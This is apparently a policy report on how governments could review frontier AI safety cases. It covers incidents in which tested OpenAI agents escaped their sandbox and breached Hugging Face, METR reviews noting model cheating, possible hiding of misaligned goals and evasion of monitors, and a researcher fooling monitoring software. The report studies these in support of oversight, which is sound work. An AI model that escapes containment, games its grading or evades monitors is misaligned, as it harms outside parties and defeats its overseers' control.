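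The contents of the log also depend on what counts as an incident. The US agencies define incidents as significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise an operator's rules or controls, and they ask companies to share near-misses too. Mowshowitz wants developers to count any attempt, even one that the model abandoned or a barrier stopped. His rule is more useful to an assessor because repeated attempts to get past a barrier are evidence about the model's behaviour even if the barrier holds.

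Staff could estimate how many incidents the log leaves out by having two methods search the same transcripts. Suppose the developer's monitor finds 40 incidents and human reviewers find 20, including 10 that the monitor also found. The monitor caught half of what the reviewers found, so if the methods are independent, it probably caught about half of all incidents. That puts the total at around 80. The two methods found 50 different incidents between them, so they missed about 30. If both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

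### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", according to OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how the benchmark graded them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*.

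OpenAI introduced its safety cases for training later, so the claims in this table are those its set-up implied. The questions are those an assessor could have asked before the test began.

| Implied claim | What happened | Question to ask beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet from the sandbox | They got online | Which services can code in the sandbox reach, and who has tried each one as a way out? |
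| Reducing refusals is safe because the sandbox contains the model | Models with reduced refusals attacked a real company | What still limits the model if the sandbox fails? |
| Agents will pursue a high score only by permitted means | They looked outside for information about grading | What could a model gain by leaving, and where is that information stored? |
| Staff would notice an escape in time to stop it | More than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach | Which monitor covers this test, who receives the alert, and when did they last rehearse? |

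These questions are easier to write with hindsight, but a reviewer could have asked the one about monitoring without foreseeing how the agents would escape. After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Asking beforehand for a list of unmonitored work would therefore probably have exposed the gap.

AI as Normal Technology argues that known control methods would have prevented the incident, though it does not regard the control of more capable agents as solved. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the models "rogue" because they were carrying out an assigned task with a faulty reward. An assessor can leave that dispute open, because the claims about containment were false whether the cause was a hidden goal or a badly designed test.

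Testing the finished model would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A government that reviewed safety cases only before public release would have had no safety case to review in July.

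### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the system no longer has the particular weakness that let the original escape go unnoticed.

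The replay is weak evidence about how the system would handle the next incident. The engineers already knew what had happened when they built the system, so they could have unintentionally designed it to recognise this particular attack. The recorded agents could not react to the new monitors, while live agents might notice them and change their behaviour. An early alert in a replay doesn't show how many false alarms staff would also have to deal with on an ordinary day, or whether the person on call would act. The 30-hour lead also depends on how slowly the original attack unfolded.

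Even if the replay were a fair trial, one detection in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, a developer would need to detect all of 29 varied incidents. Nobody has that many serious escapes on record, so staff would have to simulate them. They could write attack scenarios the monitoring team has never seen, mix them with harmless activity, and run them live without warning.

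An unplanned escape in September 2026 was a better test, because nobody had designed the monitoring system around it. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the network barrier had failed again, weeks after OpenAI strengthened it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The escape is also a single case, known partly because the monitor caught it.

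An assessor should also compare the speed of the response with the speed of the harm. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. Up to an hour could therefore pass between the concern and the pause, which would have been quick enough for the July attack but too slow for an attack that took ten minutes.

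### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should document before starting or continuing a frontier RL run. The technical part covers training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

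The guidelines, which *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 describes in detail, also cover the people who approve the run. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and the developer needs a plan to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines it. After a serious incident, the developer should publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

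These rules are better than many that Haddon-Cave found behind the Nimrod's safety case, because someone has the job of attacking the argument and someone else has the power to stop the work. But OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, and the company sets the blocking thresholds and the time limit for alerts and decides which runs need a safety case. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company prepares safety cases before "certain" runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. A run that unexpectedly produced a large increase might have no safety case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

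In the post of 18 November, OpenAI extends the approach from training to use by its own staff and then by the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These reviews resemble hold points, except that OpenAI itself grants permission to proceed, and it says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing because it cannot yet rely on the model's behaviour. It relies more on that behaviour once staff give the model access to the internet, internal messages and code. Evidence about behaviour therefore matters most when containment loosens, but much of it comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

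OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that did not exist before. This describes the difficulty fairly, and ONR's inspectors would recognise it, since they judge plants largely by practices that have worked elsewhere. But the difficulty is not a reason for an assessor to accept weaker evidence. Under affirmative safety, a developer that cannot make a rigorous case has not yet shown that the run is safe enough. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

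### No fault found, or safe choices throughout

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rest on finding no fault at release, rather than on careful decisions throughout development. Evaluation awareness strengthens this objection, because finding no fault is weak evidence about a system that may behave better while it is being observed.

Their alternative starts with risk assessment. The developer identifies hazards and the events they could lead to, assesses and controls the risks, sets an acceptable level of risk, and records all this as the basis of the safety argument. They illustrate it with a case study of two hazardous events: a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and a model with abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Decisions made long before release affect the risk of both. A developer could limit dangerous knowledge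 about weapons by changing the training data or the later stages of training. To reduce the risk of undetected deception, managers could consider, before a model is built, whether to accept a new design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read.

An assessor would then review different documents. For the weapons hazard, the case would include the developer's reasons for keeping or removing certain material, and tests of whether the removal worked. For deception, it would include the options the managers rejected and what they knew about the effect on monitoring. The tests would still matter, but passing them would support an existing explanation of why the model should be safe.

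Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because safety cases harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. They also disagree with Hilton and co-authors' suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and culture suit only less capable systems, because they think a more capable and opaque model needs a safer organisation around it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would probably agree. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote when he resigned in 2026 that the companies were not being nearly careful enough and that people needed to look beyond specific rules to culture.

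Training-stage safety cases partly answer the objection, because they require an argument while the developer can still change the tasks, the graders or the containment. Some of the guidelines also concern the kind of choice that Feakins and colleagues have in mind. For example, keeping the model's reasoning out of grading preserves a way to detect deception later.

By the time a frontier RL run begins, the developer has usually chosen the model's basic design and most of its training data. The September guidelines do not cover use after training, and the November post has a separate review for each stage. Feakins and colleagues criticise such divisions because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping one list of hazards from the first design decision until the model is retired, and updating it at every review.

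Making the safety case earlier does not by itself change the developer's reasoning. A developer could run its behavioural tests halfway through training, find nothing, and continue on the same grounds as before. To check whether the reasoning has changed, an assessor could ask what the developer decided differently because of a hazard, and what it gave up as a result. A good answer might be that it rejected a faster design because monitors could no longer follow the model's reasoning.

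## What governments can demand and what outside reviews have found so far

An assessor needs a legal right or the developer's consent to see rejected designs, training records or failed tests. As of December 2026, assessors outside the EU depend mostly on consent. The EU, California, New York and Britain let a developer release a frontier model without a regulator first accepting a safety case, and Illinois has followed California's approach.

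### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator broader powers over frontier models than any other law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and answers, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

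Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model in the Act's highest risk class. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would invalidate this reasoning. This is close to a safety case, and includes something like the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' example. But the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept the report before releasing the model. If staff find a bad inference a month after release, millions of people may already be using the model, and a recall cannot retrieve published weights.

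Some developers now write one document for several regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices meet both the EU code and California's law. It draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. An assessor who reads only the Frontier Governance Framework could miss practices that a safety case depends on.

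### California, Illinois and New York

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

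The state does not have to approve the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature.

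Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using the law as a national model, but its objection is serious for anyone who reviews safety cases. A reader can compare a developer's published summary with its published framework, but needs the underlying records to know whether the summary is accurate.

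*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, takes a more favourable view, treating SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own risk management and government bodies checking their claims. California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed the frameworks should be. Few people have the expertise to help. Of those who wrote or advised on the report, one now works for the Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

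SB 53 has inspired similar laws in Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act), as Ziosi and colleagues note. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### The US government

No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for review. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The White House has discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it asks developers for their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details. The framework concerns cybersecurity and reportedly exempts cheaper models. Semafor's columnist thinks its real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones. For that purpose, the government mainly needs to know what a model can do. Reviewing a safety case also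 requires judging the protections around the model.

In September 2026, the largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, investigate and publish. The Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to produce documents, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but that is different from a review before release.

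The government can still restrict access to a model, as it did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5. It had published no standard of acceptable risk, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether the reported bypass of the model's safeguards was serious enough to justify the restriction.

### Britain

Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, and AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government could legislate if the agreements no longer gave adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

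That access depends on decisions made abroad. The Indian Express describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan later announced that AISI was testing the latest models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

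TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports how representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee they would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. OpenAI's representative said the company would investigate at once and could halt training or deployment. Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both warned that they do not always control models that run on other companies' infrastructure. Anthropic's promise reverses the burden of proof under affirmative safety, because officials would have to show that the model is dangerous and Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Officials who have never had access to the model will struggle to produce such evidence.

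| | What the government can obtain | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents, answers and access to evaluate the model | Require restriction, withdrawal or recall; no approval step |
| US government | Early access and test results by agreement | No approval step; it has used export controls against one model |
| California | Published framework and risk summaries, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Seek penalties for violations; no approval step |
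| New York (from January 2027) | Published framework, incident reports | Seek penalties for violations; no approval step |
| Illinois | Disclosures under a framework similar to California's | Follows the Californian approach |
| UK | Early access by agreement | Ask the developer to act |

### What government testers publish

AISI has published detailed results for several models, including its simulated network attacks with Claude Mythos Preview. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor also published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports describe what the testers tried and what the model did, but do not include a judgment on whether it was safe enough to release. The public cannot tell how many other tests the institutes ran without publishing the results.

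### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the closest thing to an independent review of a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take autonomously and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose.

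The document has the structure of a safety case. It covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. It also makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

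METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took nearly ten weeks. A small team received a draft on 20 August and the last version on 26 October. Both models the report covered, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, were already on the market. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below a higher threshold for autonomy.

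METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including whether training had weakened a capability under test, whether the model did large amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote, and whether METR's access allowed it to match the best performance seen inside the company. METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to its staff so that they could notice any false ones. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. A government could reuse the checklist with little change.

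Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought during training. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The reviewers knew the argument depended on this assumption, and asking about it twice was enough to prompt the revision.

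METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. If one in five knowledgeable employees could have pointed out a false answer, METR would have had an 80% chance of missing it with one interview and about an 11% chance with ten.

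The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they had three significant disagreements. They thought the model might have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, and that this would not require the ability to deceive on complex tasks. They also thought Anthropic had underestimated how far evaluation awareness could distort its alignment tests. Finally, for some routes to sabotage, including poisoning training data, Anthropic had not explained how it decided that the sabotage would be too complex for the model.

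METR also questioned the evidence from trials in which auditors found faults that researchers had planted in a model. Those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them showed little about whether the auditors would notice a rare or subtle one. Blind tests with hidden goals have the same limit.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic addressed more than the difference between the totals. The lower totals do not show that the model became safer, because most of the changes were to the report.

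METR agreed with Anthropic's redactions and told readers which ones affected its assessment. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes.

### Claude Opus 4.6

For its next model-specific report, Anthropic gave METR much less time. METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. The reviewers had the unredacted report, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, which led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones.

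METR's main objection was again to the alignment tests. It listed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not fully explained or caught. For example, METR's time-horizon measurements included 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. METR used different equipment and detection methods for the two models, so the comparison is rough, but the result gave METR a reason to suspect that other misbehaviour had gone unnoticed. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

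The reviewers also found little evidence of limits on what the model could do without human help. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Preliminary METR results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning turned off, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to do the same.

In response to private questions, Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological faults, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. The correction supported Anthropic's conclusion, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments. Dallas similarly advises ONR's inspectors to treat one weakness as a sign of others.

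METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. If Anthropic chose that 10% at random, a single bad session would go unmonitored 90% of the time, and three bad sessions would all go unmonitored about 73% of the time.

METR (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A government reviewing the case before release would not have had that evidence and might well have sent the case back.

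### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

The clearest result came from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, the company again relied mostly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

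Five of the 16 participants did not at first answer "unlikely". Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that a private conversation with their employer could push people towards the reassuring answer, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw.

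The other answers were not very informative either. The lowest option on the form was a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all sixteen employees thought the chance was 49% or zero. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%.

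METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without a supporting argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

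METR concluded that the evidence in the report was not enough to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some issues as critical.

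A reviewer can reasonably believe a conclusion that the developer has failed to support. Under affirmative safety, a government assessor would still have to fail the case, even if they privately expected the model to be harmless. The assessor could let the developer add the outside evidence and resubmit. If the assessor passed the case as submitted, the developer would learn that a weak survey is good enough as long as nothing has gone wrong yet.

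METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of the report as received and one that accounted for expected corrections, and advised readers to rely on the original. ONR's inspectors likewise rate the first formal submission.

METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a draft 39 days later, on 14 April. The review covered one section of one report. On that evidence, the 30 days in the White House framework would be too short to review a full safety case, unless the government had several teams or received the argument well before the model.

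### What a review of the argument can miss

In a broader exercise, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents could start operating outside their developer's control.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and attacked its monitoring software as a hostile model might. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A reader of Anthropic's written case could not have learned how easily they failed. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. That conclusion applies only while a model has to write down its plans, and METR's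 preliminary results with Opus 4.5 are a reason to keep checking whether the conclusion still holds.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters that should have blocked dangerous biological requests did not run on contractor chats for eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. An assessor of a safeguard argument should ask for a list of every route by which people can reach the model, and check a sample of logs from each to see whether the filters were on.

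None of these reviews can show how often developers' safety cases are sound. Anthropic chose to submit its reports, and a company that expected a damaging review could have declined. Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews of its reports, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if nothing appeared.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

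In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company prefers to show it to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. This is an improvement on a few months earlier, when Anthropic had a veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the withheld information.

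Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. A reviewer who cannot see the architecture may have to take the company's word that the model does little hidden computation, which was one of the assumptions on METR's 2025 checklist.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

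Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. ONR also charges the companies it reviews, but a reactor designer cannot hire a different regulator.

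### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to reach terms. In October, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which matters because reviewers depend on staff to tell them where to look.

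On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

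Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI decides what each evaluator receives based on what the assessment requires. That may be enough to test a claim chosen in advance, but an evaluator with narrow access is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to look for.

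Neither company has said that its evaluators have the right to delay a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which would at least make it obvious when a company went ahead even though a claim had been falsified.

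Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets the company ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A government inspector with a legal power to interview staff would not need the company's confirmation before using what staff said.

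## How a government review could be organised and decided

A government that gained the power to refuse approval for a model would need a procedure for using that power. Many parts of such a procedure already exist. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has rules for questioning a company and recording its answers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how long outside reviewers need, and several American proposals set deadlines. Nobody has combined these parts into one procedure for AI, so the order and length of its stages have to be inferred.

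### From first notice to decision

The review should begin before the safety case arrives. *The Frontier Scenario* is Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of how its blueprint for federal law might work. In it, a developer gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. A real developer could send a draft scope with such a notice, stating which version of the model the case will cover, who will use it and how, and which harms the case must rule out. Once both sides agree on the scope, assessors can write down what a sound case would have to contain, as ONR's inspectors do, and reserve computing power for their tests.

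The review period should start only when the submission is complete. ONR has a similar rule for its design assessments, where no step begins until every technical topic is ready. For AI, a complete submission would include the safety case, approved by the developer's management, along with the evidence it cites and the records needed to repeat the tests. Staff could check this in a few days. Without this check, a developer could hand over its transcripts on day 20 of a 30-day review and leave the assessors ten days to read them.

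Some specialists then examine the reasoning, while others examine the evidence on capabilities, safeguards, behaviour and containment. In the scenario, a separate team from a national laboratory re-tests the model without its mitigations, in an isolated environment that the government controls, using tests the company has never seen. The company supplies the model and the computing power but is not present during the tests. The team gets the model to perform well enough on hacking tasks to cross a threshold that the company's own tests had placed it just below. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this would happen. A real re-test should concentrate on claims like this one, where a slightly higher score would change the conclusion.

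Assessors should send their questions as a single list, graded the way ONR grades its questions, so that the developer knows which answers could decide the outcome. Unicorn AI has seven days to answer a letter of findings. That is enough time to find a document but often not enough to repeat an experiment, so a developer should be able to reply with a dated plan, and the time limit should be paused until it delivers the work.

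The assessors' report should state, for each main claim, whether the evidence supports it and which doubts remain. If two assessors disagree, the report should give both views. It should leave out the model's economic benefits, which are for the decision-maker to weigh.

The decision-maker can accept the case, accept it with conditions or refuse it. A condition is suitable only for a gap that cannot lead to serious harm before the developer closes it. A developer with an out-of-date staff training plan could have a month to replace it. A developer that has not tested its filters on an access route should close that route until it has. Every condition needs a deadline and a consequence that takes effect automatically if the developer misses it, such as the end of public access. A refusal should name the claims that failed so that the developer can revise them.

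Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that decisions to block a model should follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Such a process would presumably include an appeal. Under affirmative safety, the model would stay unreleased during the appeal.

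### What fits in 30 days and what needs 90

American proposals tend to allow 30 days for a review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set that limit for the voluntary White House framework. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. METR took 14 days to draft its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but 39 days for a single section of another report.

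The day counts in this table are estimates, and the last column gives the practice or proposal behind each stage.

| Stage | 30-day review | 90-day review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Days 1–2 | Days 1–5 | ONR's readiness reviews |
| Check of the reasoning | Days 3–8 | Days 6–25 | ONR's guidance to inspectors |
| Re-testing | Days 3–17, automated tests in one or two areas | Days 6–60, every area the case relies on | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
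| Opposing team | Days 3–20 | Days 6–65 | Clymer and colleagues' "risk case" |
| Written questions | One round, seven days to answer | Two rounds, with time to repeat an experiment | ONR; Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Assessors' report | Days 21–25 | Days 66–80 | ONR's topic reports |
| Decision | Days 26–30 | Days 81–90 | Inference |

The longer review can produce much stronger evidence about safeguards. If five red-teamers work 30 hours a week for two weeks and find no bypass, they have shown only that finding one takes at least about 100 hours of work on average. Ten people working at the same rate for eight weeks, also without finding a bypass, could raise that minimum to about 800 hours. Ninety days also leave time to interview staff, attack the monitoring from inside the company and check a corrected result. Neither period is long enough for a new laboratory trial with human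 volunteers.

A 30-day review makes sense for a model that differs little from one the government has already accepted, since assessors can concentrate on the differences. A first model above a dangerous-capability threshold needs a longer review. Any release of model weights also needs a longer review, because nobody can undo the release.

The proposals also differ on when a review should happen. Unicorn AI faces one evaluation before internal use and another before public release, but none before training. Under that rule, the government might have had no evaluation under way when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well. Thirty days should be enough for a review before a large training run, because the model does not yet exist and the safety case is mostly about containment and monitoring.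 The 90-day review could come before the first wide internal use, with a shorter one before public release. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models. Assessors could rerun some automated tests in that time but could not complete even the shorter review.

### The opposing team and the dispute over risk cases

The opposing team would write the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose, an argument that the system is dangerous. The Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases, which Feakins and colleagues cite as an objection, has little bearing on using one alongside a safety case.

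A more serious difficulty is that a decision-maker may treat the two opposing documents like the sides of a lawsuit and pick the more persuasive one. The developer could then win despite large gaps in its safety case, because the opposing team was weak. That would contradict affirmative safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The decision-maker should therefore treat the risk case as a source of defeaters for the developer to answer. Even if the team finds none, the safety case must still be supported by its own evidence.

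If an opposing team attacks a safety case and finds no fatal flaw, that result deserves some weight. Suppose 30% of submitted cases contain a fatal flaw, and a good team finds half of these flaws and never reports a false one. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the case is fatally flawed falls from 30% to about 18%, which is useful but far from reassuring. A team with little time or access might find only one flaw in ten, in which case finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 28%.

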